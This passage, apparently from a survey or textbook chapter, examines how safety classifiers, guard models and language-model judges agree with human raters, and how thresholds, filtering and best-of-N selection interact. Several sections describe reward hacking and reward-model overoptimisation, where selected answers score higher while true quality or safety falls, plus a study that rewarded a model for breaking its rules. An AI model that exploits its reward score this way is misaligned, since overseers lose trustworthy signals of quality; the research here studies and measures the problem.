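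$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter accepted only one in 100 million texts about actresses, the loss on a 100-token text about them would rise by at most 18.4/100, or about 0.18 per token. That is less than the 0.29 by which the strictest training filter raised the overall loss, yet the model would almost never write about actresses. A large increase in loss for one group is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small increase doesn't rule it out. Counting how often each group appears in the accepted and rejected texts would reveal this filter's bias.

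### Leaving toxic text in

Filtering the training text also removes examples from which a model could learn to recognise toxicity. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether it is better to keep such text and deal with the toxicity later. They trained models of about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, adding enough from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data.

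Without further treatment, models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic. But the extra 4chan text also made toxicity easier to find in the models' internal activity, and so easier to suppress. The researchers suppressed it by steering, which shifts some of that activity away from the direction associated with toxicity. After steering, models trained on data with 10% 4chan text were the least toxic. The table shows toxicity on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

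| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 (2.60) | 46.1 (2.62) |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 (2.62) | 24.8 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 24.8 (2.63) | 20.1 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 20.4 (2.72) | 14.3 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 13.3 (2.88) | 7.1 (3.23) |
| DPO | 29.7 (2.71) | 13.0 (2.73) |

The comparison overstates the 4chan models' advantage at the higher steering strengths, because the same strength worsened their predictions more. Medium steering of the 4chan model worsened predictions about as much as strong steering of the clean model, and toxicity was similar, at 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean one. On a second set of prompts, Toxigen, the 4chan model was much less toxic at these same settings, scoring 8.2 compared with 19.8. The DPO result is more convincing, since toxicity fell by more than half with almost no change in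 loss.

Li and colleagues call their experiments a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. That claim is too strong, because the models were small and only Perspective graded their output. Welbl and colleagues found earlier that Perspective's high scores became unreliable after strong detoxification, so human ratings would be needed to show whether the steered models were really less toxic. Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text is also more toxic than the one trained on clean text.

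Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a stricter training filter produces a safer chatbot. Li and colleagues also cite Longpre and colleagues (2023), who found that filtering made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions. The developers of Llama 2 had kept toxic text in its training data partly so that the model would be better at identifying toxicity.

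### The best of N answers

Developers usually use a reward model to find the highest-scoring answers, which makes its errors more dangerous. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. Suppose that one answer in 100 is harmful but scores higher than any good answer. A single answer then has a 1% chance of being harmful in this way. The chance rises to $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%, for the best of 10 and to 63% for the best of 100, even though the reward model is equally accurate on each answer.

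Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been very expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then picked answers using a small reward model and checked the quality with the large one.

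They measured how far selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally write, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N, it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true quality, as judged by the large reward model, follows the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. The table uses the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

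| N | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these values, picking from 60,000 answers is hardly better than picking from four. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

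The small reward model's scores kept rising while the true quality of the answers fell. A developer who judged progress by the share of answers above a fixed reward score would therefore see steady improvement as the answers got worse.

Ordinary random error can't explain the decline. If the reward score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero, then the expected true quality of an answer with score $s$ is

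$$s \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls as scores rise only if the errors are of a different kind, for example if the reward model badly overrates certain features of some unusual answers.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues also tested a penalty on the KL divergence, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early and did not improve quality at a given divergence, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

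### Later results on language models

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO, which train a model directly on comparisons. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

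Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with newer models and asked how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. A reward model with 70 billion parameters played the part of the people, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain was roughly proportional to

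$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, optimising harder gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. Collecting more comparisons helps slowly: going from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about a quarter, if all of them were relevant to the prompts in use. The formula fitted the experiments closely, but like Gao and colleagues' curve, it describes how well small reward models imitate a large one. Unlike the large model, people disagree with each other, and they may make different kinds of errors.

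Other recent work studies best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as the point beyond which true quality drops below its earlier level while the reward score keeps rising. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measured quality by how often the chosen answer would win a comparison. They found that best-of-N is still open to reward hacking on this measure and proposed a variant that provably eliminates it.

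### Seventy-five plans for a robot

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied selection that includes a safety check, using a simulated robot arm. At each step, a model used camera images and instructions to propose N short sequences of movements. A second program, the verifier, simulated each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, such as making its simulated arm respond too strongly to commands.

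In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, raising N from 30 to 75 increased safety violations from 5 in 50 attempts (10%) to 9 in 50 (18%). This increase could easily be chance, and the researchers chose this group because it showed the effect. Over all 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 reduced the violation rate slightly, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, it fell to 4.5%. The verifier's errors therefore removed about four fifths of the safety benefit, but they did not usually make a larger N harmful.

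In a further test, more relevant to thresholds, the researchers discarded every proposal that the verifier predicted would break a safety rule, then picked the one with the most progress from the rest. The robot's choice was unsafe in 95 decisions when there were 5 proposals to choose from, and in 161 when there were 75. A stricter check wouldn't have helped, because the verifier had predicted no violations for any of these unsafe choices. A chatbot that picks the most helpful of many answers that pass a safety threshold could have the same problem.

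### Separate scorers

The simplest defence is to train or filter with one scorer and test with another. Welbl and colleagues filtered outputs with a classifier based on BERT, a language model, and tested the results with Perspective. The second scorer can catch some of what the first misses. The table shows how well each scorer's ranking of the texts matched the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

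| Model | Perspective | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training text filtered with Perspective at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Outputs filtered with BERT | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| PPLM steering | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The second row supports using separate scorers for filtering and evaluation, since filtering the training text with Perspective hurt Perspective's own ranking much more than BERT's. The third row fits less well, because filtering with BERT also hurt Perspective's ranking but left BERT's intact. This is possibly because both classifiers learned from Jigsaw's labelled comments and recognise much the same abuse. Once the BERT filter had removed that abuse, the texts that Perspective still flagged would mostly be its own mistakes. The researchers also used Perspective scores to choose the texts for rating, which may have affected the comparison.

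A separate scorer is therefore most useful if it was trained on different labels. Even then, it needs checking on the filtered model's output, because its precision on ordinary text is a poor predictor of its precision on that output.

### Ensembles and gentler selection

Another defence is to use several scorers and accept an answer only if all of them pass it. If each of three scorers passes 10% of unsafe answers and their errors are independent, only 0.1% get past all three, but the figure stays at 10% if they all make the same mistakes. The scorers' false alarms also add up, as they do when a service has a threshold for each category.

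Scorers that share training data are likely to share mistakes. Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles can reduce the damage from over-optimisation, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier paper whose title includes the finding that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". For evaluation, Welbl and colleagues recommend combining measures of different problems, so that a fall in toxicity can't hide a loss of ability in some dialect.

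Developers can also rely less on the single highest score. Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-N, which picks a proposal at random but favours high scores. With 75 proposals, it reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% under one kind of verifier error and from 9.5% to 7.2% under another. How strongly it should favour high scores depended on the kind of error, so a developer would need to know what was wrong with the verifier to choose the setting. Adjusting the weights for safety and progress worked very well on tasks near human hands, but under one kind of error it made results worse across the other tasks.

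### New human labels

Only people can show whether a score still matches human judgement after selection, and they have to rate the new model's output. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a way to use such ratings before optimising. A developer collects two or more human ratings for each of a few hundred texts and compares them with the scores. The method then predicts the gain in human-rated quality at a small KL divergence $D$ as

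$$A\sqrt{D} + BD$$

$A$ measures how closely the score and the human ratings rise together. $B$ corrects for the effect of concentrating selection on high-scoring texts, and a negative value means the gains are starting to level off. Two scorers with the same overall correlation with human ratings can have different values of $B$, so we can't tell from the correlation alone which is safer to optimise.

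In tests on summaries, translations and stories, the predictions were more accurate than those based on $A$ alone. But Choi and colleagues checked them only up to a divergence of 0.10, and choosing the better of just two answers gives a divergence of 0.19 by the best-of-N formula. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was only about half of what their idealised form of optimisation would give at the same divergence. A developer can use the method to spot a scorer that is poor from the start, but not to predict where quality will begin to fall.

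Ratings collected after training don't have this limitation, but it takes many ratings to find the remaining toxic texts. Welbl and colleagues drew 105 of each model's 300 texts from the lowest quarter of the toxicity scale, where nearly all of a filtered model's output falls. Even if raters had found nothing toxic among those 105, the true rate of toxic texts in that quarter could still have been almost 3%. The developer would also have to collect new ratings after training the model against the score again.

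## Do newer classifiers and language-model judges agree better with people?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use guard models, which apply a written policy, or general language models prompted to act as judges. Unlike Perspective, both can process the request together with the answer. This gives them the information needed to identify "Combining the two is a lovely way to get a deeper clean" as dangerous when "the two" are bleach and ammonia.

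### From a policy to a probability

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba. The prompt for each model contains a task description, a safety policy with categories such as violence and self-harm, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The model then outputs a safety label and a category. When it classifies a chatbot's answer, it also outputs whether the chatbot refused, so a developer can count refusals separately without deciding whether a bare refusal is harmless.

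Meta's Llama Guard and the open model WildGuard work in much the same way. Google's ShieldGemma outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether a text breaks a given rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies whatever policy the developer writes and reasons about it before giving a verdict.

A guard like this is a language model, so it has a probability for every word it could write next. A developer can turn the probabilities of the two labels into a score:

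$$p = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{safe})}$$

If the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.6, the score is 0.33. Choosing the more likely label is the same as using a threshold of 0.5, which would pass this text, while a threshold of 0.3 would flag it. The score is less useful when the guard reasons before giving its verdict, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by then, so the score is likely to be close to 0 or 1.

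This score needs checking against human labels as much as a toxicity score does. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set made the guard more lenient, and it passed some borderline texts it had previously flagged. Probability theory predicts this. If a guard's scores match its training data, doubling the safe examples halves the odds it gives that a text is unsafe. A text that scored 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1) would then score 0.43 (0.75 to 1) and pass a threshold of 0.5, though it is no safer. Jigsaw's half-toxic calibration set caused the same problem for Perspective.

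Some guards check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes a version of Qwen3Guard that gives a new label after every token, based on the text so far. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a guard that the researchers tested at intervals of ten tokens. At that interval, a 500-token answer gets 50 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of safe answers would trigger at least one. The real figure would be lower because successive checks cover nearly the same text, but a developer has to measure it on whole answers.

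### A third label

Most guard models label content only as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team consider two labels too few because applications differ in what they count as unsafe. Qwen3Guard therefore adds a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on which policy applies. Controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

The middle label, "controversial", allows for texts that have no single right answer, but it comes from disagreement between models rather than between people. The team split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any text on which the two models differed was labelled "controversial". The report is inconsistent about which mix makes a model stricter, but this doesn't affect the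 method, because a text gets the middle label whichever model flagged it.

The middle label probably does roughly what two thresholds on a single score would do. Suppose one model is trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, and the other on the reverse. The first flags a text only if a balanced model would score it above 2/3, while the second flags it if that score would be above 1/3. The two models disagree on texts that score between 1/3 and 2/3, and those texts get the middle label.

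A text can fall in that range because it divides people or because the training data contained few texts like it. A text that splits people evenly can still be labelled "unsafe" with high confidence if the training labels for similar texts were consistent. Running Qwen3Guard on conversations with a hundred ratings each, such as those in DICES, would show whether the ones it labels "controversial" divided the raters most.

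*PGuard* compared its guard with Qwen3Guard on test data that had only two labels, so it counted Qwen3Guard's third label, "controversial", as unsafe. It fitted its own guard's threshold on separate data but ran most rivals with default settings, so part of any advantage may come from the threshold.

### Strict or loose

The Qwen Team compared Qwen3Guard with other guard models on seven sets of English requests. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version and two other models. The averages for the separate modes were calculated from the published scores.

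| Test set | Qwen3Guard, strict | Qwen3Guard, loose | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 51.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 | 67.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 70.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 73.0 |
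| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 75.9 |

Loose mode scores 14 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat but 15 points lower on Aegis. The people who labelled the two sets evidently had different standards for what counts as harmful, so no single setting can match both.

The report gives Qwen3Guard an average of 90.0, which would put it first, but that average uses whichever mode scored better on each test set. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. A developer may reasonably choose a mode to suit their policy, but the comparison is unfair because the mode was picked after the test results were known, and there was no such choice for the other models.

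On answers, the advantage doesn't depend on this choice. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averages 83.6 in strict mode over seven sets, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard and 67.5 for Llama Guard 4. But it scores only 69.8 on answers from the Safe RLHF project.

The guards also disagree with each other, and differences in strictness only partly explain why. ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter version scores 10 points higher than WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation data but 19 points lower on Aegis. Newer versions don't always match the labels better. Llama Guard 4 has a lower average score than Llama Guard 3 on both requests and answers. Each maker trained its guard on its own policy, so a low score may reflect a difference in policy rather than poor classification.

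Guards are still far better than older classifiers at recognising toxic requests to chatbots. On ToxicChat, Perspective has an F1 of about 5% and OpenAI's older moderation service about 21%, calculated from Lin and colleagues' precision and recall figures. The guards in the Qwen report score between 51% and 83%. The two tests may not have used exactly the same requests, but that could not explain such a large gap.

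Qwen3Guard's training data probably still has some of the older faults. People labelled some of the 1.19 million examples and a vote among Qwen language models labelled others, so Qwen3Guard partly learned to imitate other models. The vote had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled sample. If precision and recall were both 0.9, a tenth of the vote's "unsafe" labels would be wrong, and the vote would miss a tenth of the unsafe texts.

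Qwen3Guard's developers paired unsafe requests with similar safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to stop the guard from reacting to irrelevant words. This pair teaches it to ignore "make", but "bomb" still appears only in the unsafe request. A safe question about bath bombs would be better because it also contains "bomb". The policy also lists offensive language as an unethical act, so a guard that follows it closely could still flag the sweary but correct warning about bleach. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages supply about 95% of its training data. A developer working in any of the others would need to check it on local examples.

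### Three judges and two people

Model judges need no special training, so a researcher can write a prompt and have thousands of ratings the same day. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that relying on such ratings can go badly wrong. It studied chatbots that look up documents, some of them misleading, and then give advice on subjects such as health and finance. The chatbots often acknowledged conflicting evidence but still recommended something dangerous.

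Their judges were three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A judge rated each answer from 0 (safe) to 3 (severe), and a rating of 2 or more counted as dangerous. Two annotators also rated 194 answers. The table compares the judges with these human labels. The last three columns are approximate values calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Answers called dangerous | False-positive rate | Kappa | Precision | Recall | Raw agreement |
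|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 41% | 38% | 0.12 | 21% | 58% | 61% |
| 7 billion | 55% | 50% | 0.14 | 23% | 83% | 55% |
| 14 billion | 32% | 24% | 0.38 | 36% | 77% | 76% |

People called only 15% of the answers dangerous, so a judge that called everything safe would have agreed with them 85% of the time, more often than any of the three judges did. The largest judge was clearly the best, but nearly two thirds of the answers it called dangerous were safe according to people.

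The annotators agreed with each other much better, with a kappa of 0.66 on the full scale and 0.73 on whether an answer was dangerous. But only 45 answers were rated by both annotators. The published figures imply that they both called three of these dangerous and disagreed about two. If they had also disagreed about one of the three, the kappa of 0.73 would have been about 0.54. Later labelling supports the original result, as two annotators rated 450 pairs of responses and again reached 0.66.

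The judges' typical mistake was to treat a discussion of danger as dangerous, and they often flagged answers that described a risk and declined to give harmful advice. The Safe RLHF cost model made a similar mistake with a warning about social engineering. A small model that reads the request and the answer together has the information it needs to avoid this error, but may still make it.

Such errors can also distort comparisons between models. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges' rankings of the chatbots had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with people's rankings. In one experiment, the researchers told a chatbot called Mistral-7B to reconcile any conflicting evidence before making a recommendation. The smallest judge rated 18% of answers as dangerous without this instruction and 57% with it, while people rated 6% and 5% as dangerous. The instruction probably led the chatbot to talk more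 about risks, and the judge to misclassify that talk as dangerous.

Yu and colleagues treat the judges' danger rates as upper limits and call their paper a qualitative diagnosis rather than a precise measurement. They also had people check the main conclusions. In the human labels too, chatbots that acknowledged a conflict were no less likely to give dangerous advice.

### Kappa 0.38 and 94% agreement

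GPT-4.1, the judge in Han and colleagues' test of camera assistants, came much closer to the majority vote on their 225 answers. The researchers published raw agreement and F1 but no kappa. Together, these two figures are enough to estimate it. If the judge and the people disagree on $E$ answers, the number they both call unsafe is

$$\frac{E \times F_1}{2(1-F_1)}$$

The judge and the human raters agreed on 93.8% of answers, which means they disagreed on 14. With an F1 of 0.951, both called about 136 answers unsafe and about 75 safe. They would agree about 54% of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.87. The same calculation works for the judge's verdicts on whether the assistants understood a request.

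| Question | Raw agreement | F1 | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the answer unsafe? | 93.8% | 95.1% | 0.87 |
| Did the assistant understand what the user wanted to do? | 80.0% | 86.8% | 0.45–0.48 |
| Did it identify who could be hurt? | 96.4% | 97.3% | 0.92 |
| Did it identify how? | 88.4% | 91.5% | 0.73–0.74 |
| Did it identify the consequence? | 92.4% | 93.6% | 0.84 |

Chance alone would produce more than 60% agreement in the second row, because most answers showed that the assistant had understood the user's aim. This makes the 80% agreement less impressive.

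Even after conversion to kappa, these figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.38 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, because kappa depends on how common unsafe answers are. About three fifths of the answers in Han and colleagues' test were unsafe, compared with 15% in the study of the Qwen judge. If the Qwen judge kept the same recall and false-positive rate on a set where half the answers were unsafe, its kappa would rise to about 0.53.

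This explains only part of the gap. GPT-4.1 is a more capable model, and for the questions about understanding, it also had a reference answer to compare with. It may also be easier to judge whether an assistant helped with a harmful request than whether financial or medical advice is dangerous. The human labels differ too, because taking the majority label from three people removes some individual mistakes. People's disagreement with each other still limits how well any single verdict can match them.

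"Unsafe" also has an odd meaning in this test. The judge gives 0 for a refusal, 1 for a warning or a safe alternative, 2 for an answer that overlooks the risk, and 3 for a failure to answer for some other reason. Both 2 and 3 count as unsafe, so an assistant that can't make out the video is counted as unsafe. This was rare where the researchers reported it, at 3 to 5 of 290 answers, but it could matter a lot for a weaker assistant.

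The judge was less reliable when it had to choose among all four labels. Raw agreement was 88.2%, but the average F1 across the labels was 75.4%, so the judge must have done considerably worse on at least one label.

### When another model gives the verdict

Some researchers check a threshold against a second model instead of people. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeThink, a method that monitors a chatbot as it reasons step by step before answering. A reward model trained for harmlessness scores each step from −1 to 1. If the score falls below 0, SafeThink inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the chatbot try again. This reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 63% to 6%.

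Ghosal and colleagues justify the threshold by showing that the share of safe responses levels off at about 90% once the score is above 0. They conclude that staying above the threshold is sufficient for safety. But GPT-4 labelled the responses as safe or unsafe, so the 90% reflects how well the reward score agrees with GPT-4, not with people. Rescaling a reward score to run from −1 to 1 also doesn't make 0 the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

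How far the true rate could be from 90% depends on GPT-4's own errors. If a judge flags a share $q$ of the responses, with a recall of $r$ and a false-positive rate of $f$, the true unsafe share is

$$\frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

If GPT-4 flags 10% of the responses above the threshold, the share that is actually unsafe depends on its error rates. That share would be about 6% if GPT-4 catches 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and about 15% if it catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%. A few hundred human labels could show which is closer. Even if GPT-4 is right about every response, one in ten above the threshold is unsafe, and the levelling off suggests that a higher threshold would not catch many of them.

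Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a stronger judge and gave it more careful instructions. They trained a language model to follow a set of rules, then rewarded it for breaking them, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the harm in its answers from 1 to 5. The prompt told the judge that a refusal, a warning or an off-topic answer causes no harm and should get a 1. The small Qwen judges made the mistake this rule addresses, but their prompt didn't include the rule. Some of the difference between judges that looks like an effect of size might therefore be due to better instructions.

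A request counted as harmful if the average rating of its three answers was at least 3. A request with ratings of 1, 1 and 5 would average 2.3 and count as harmless, even though a 5 on this scale means the answer enabled catastrophic harm. Judging requests by their worst answer would require a threshold on the highest rating.

Claude models had also generated training data and supplied rewards in this study, so the researchers rescored their major results with other judge models, and the main findings held. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one judge's quirks, but different judges can make the same mistake. Yu and colleagues' two smaller judges had a kappa of 0.31 with each other, more than twice what either had with people. Agreement between two models can therefore overstate their agreement with people, particularly if they come from the same family, as those two did.

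Reading some of the answers can reveal a mistake that rescoring might miss. Khursheed and colleagues used another judge to look for signs of bad character in their models' answers to open questions. They had trained one model to favour America, and the judge flagged 81 of its 200 answers as subtly misaligned, 74 of them for politically sensitive views. When the researchers read the model's answers, they decided the judge was too strict about pro-American opinions. They reported only the egregious cases in their main results.

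## What can be used instead of one threshold?

When a classifier flags an answer that annotators called safe, moving the threshold is the easiest response, but whether it helps depends on the reason for the disagreement. The classifier or the annotators may have made a mistake, people may be divided about the answer, or the classifier may be measuring something other than what the annotators judged.

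### Why classifiers and annotators disagree

If a guard model flags a warning about poisonous gas because of the word "poisonous", it is wrong and needs better training examples or a replacement. Raising the threshold until the warning passes would also pass every unsafe answer with a similar score.

Wrong labels are common too. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel requests from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training and testing guard models, and 27.5% of the labels switched between safe and unsafe. The new labels aren't necessarily right, but they worked better as training data than the old ones when nothing else was changed.

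Some wrong labels come from misread instructions. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* found that some DICES raters marked conversations unsafe because the user had been abusive, although the question was about the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would help prevent this mistake. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy was unclear about both behaviors, so the developer has to decide whether to allow them and write a rule.

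A classifier can also label requests accurately and still be wrong about whether the exchange was harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether 1,050 exchanges with chatbots were harmful and agreed on 92.6% of them. Labels that described only the request matched their verdicts on 61% and 57%, mostly because chatbots had answered many harmful requests safely. No threshold on a score for requests can fix this, so the developer needs a classifier that also takes the answer as input.

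To find out which problem they have, developers can ask five new people to judge each case in a random sample of the disagreements, using the written policy. If nearly all five agree with the original annotators, the classifier is probably wrong, and if nearly all agree with the classifier, the original label is probably wrong. If the five are split, more ratings will only show more precisely how divided people are. If nearly all the disagreements involve one kind of text, such as harmful requests followed by refusals, this suggests that the classifier and the annotators are judging different things.

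### Two thresholds and a review

A developer can also pass answers that score below a low threshold, block those that score above a high one, and have people review the rest. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label could pick out a similar middle group. Suppose a classifier has scored 10,000 answers, with these results.

| Score | Answers | Share unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,400 | 0.5% | 47 | 9,353 |
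| Middle | 500 | 15% | 75 | 425 |
| High | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |

The next table compares ways to treat the middle group when the low group is always passed and the high group is always blocked. The assumed costs are $25 for a miss, $2 for a false alarm and 50 cents for a review. The table's costs are calculated from unrounded error counts.

| Treatment of the middle group | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total cost |
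|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 122 | 10 | 0 | $3,070 |
| Block all | 47 | 435 | 0 | $2,045 |
| Review, no errors | 47 | 10 | 500 | $1,445 |
| Review, 15% of verdicts wrong | 58 | 74 | 500 | $1,854 |
| Three such reviewers, majority decides | 52 | 36 | 1,500 | $2,111 |

Reviewers who are wrong 15% of the time make 75 errors in the middle group, as many as if the developer had passed all 500 answers. Their review replaces 64 misses with 64 false alarms, which is worth paying for only because a miss costs more than a false alarm. With the other costs unchanged, having one of these reviewers check each answer is cheaper than passing or blocking the whole group if a miss costs between about $6 and $42.

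Using three reviewers more than halves the errors in the middle group but costs more overall than blocking that group. This result is optimistic because it assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Reviewers may also disagree about a contested answer without any of them being mistaken, and the decision then depends on who is on duty.

The costs also determine where the two thresholds should go. If reviewers are accurate, the lower one is $c_R/c_{FN}$, as in the earlier rule for moderators. Reviewing an answer with probability $p$ of being unsafe is also cheaper than blocking it when $c_R < (1-p)\,c_{FP}$, so the developer should review answers in the range

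$$\frac{c_R}{c_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c_R}{c_{FP}}$$

With the costs above, the developer should review answers with a 2% to 75% chance of being unsafe. If a review costs as much as a false alarm, the upper limit is 0 and the developer should review none.

None of these treatments catches the 47 unsafe answers in the low group. Reviewers would have to check about 200 low-group answers on average to find one, compared with about seven in the middle group. Conformal risk control can set the lower threshold so that expected misses stay within a limit, but reviewers may then have to check many more answers.

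### Predicting how people will split

A middling score can mean that people disagree or that the classifier is uncertain. Human review can resolve the classifier's uncertainty but not people's disagreement, so a developer would benefit from predicting the distribution of people's ratings.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict what share of people will give a text a certain label. The texts were labelled for hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. If the actual share is $p$ and the model predicts $\hat p$, the error is $|p-\hat p|$. They also checked whether the predicted variance, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, was higher for texts that divided people more. Neither measure is enough alone. For example, if 20% of people object to a text and the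 model predicts 80%, the actual and predicted variance are both 0.16, but the model wrongly predicts that most people object.

Developers can estimate disagreement by asking a model directly what share of people would choose a label, or by asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On texts that divided people, the direct question gave the smaller error in 98% of comparisons. Repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label, so a developer who tests only majority-label predictions could choose the worse method for finding disagreement.

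On divisive texts, models trained to reason on problems with one correct answer beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons, although asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped them. The 18% figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, and none of the tasks measured whether an answer was harmless.

A panel of models is a poor substitute for a panel of people. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 language models rate how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were, and for a typical association, the models agreed with each other more than people did. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites another study that found that disagreement among models only partly matched disagreement among people. Training a small model to predict how people's ratings will split is an alternative, but Ni and colleagues say it takes thousands of texts with several human ratings each.

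Even an imperfect score usually contains more information than a yes-or-no label. Li and colleagues compared the guard model WildGuard with the harm ratings in PluriHarms, on a scale from 0 to 1. WildGuard's average error was 0.364 with its probabilities and 0.403 with its yes-or-no labels. Random ratings had an error of 0.386, so the labels did worse than chance. The test contained mostly borderline requests, for which a rating of exactly 0 or 1 is likely to be far off.

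A developer who can predict that 40% of people will find a text harmful still has to decide what to do with it. They might allow it on a forum for adults, block it in a children's app, or let users set their own limits for content that affects only them.

### Choosing a jury

Where people are divided, a developer can decide openly whose opinions count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer set the make-up of a simulated jury, for example six women and six men. The method randomly draws 100 such juries from individual raters who fit the descriptions. A model predicts how each juror would rate a new comment, from 0 for not toxic to 4 for extremely toxic, without any person rating it. The method averages the predictions within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

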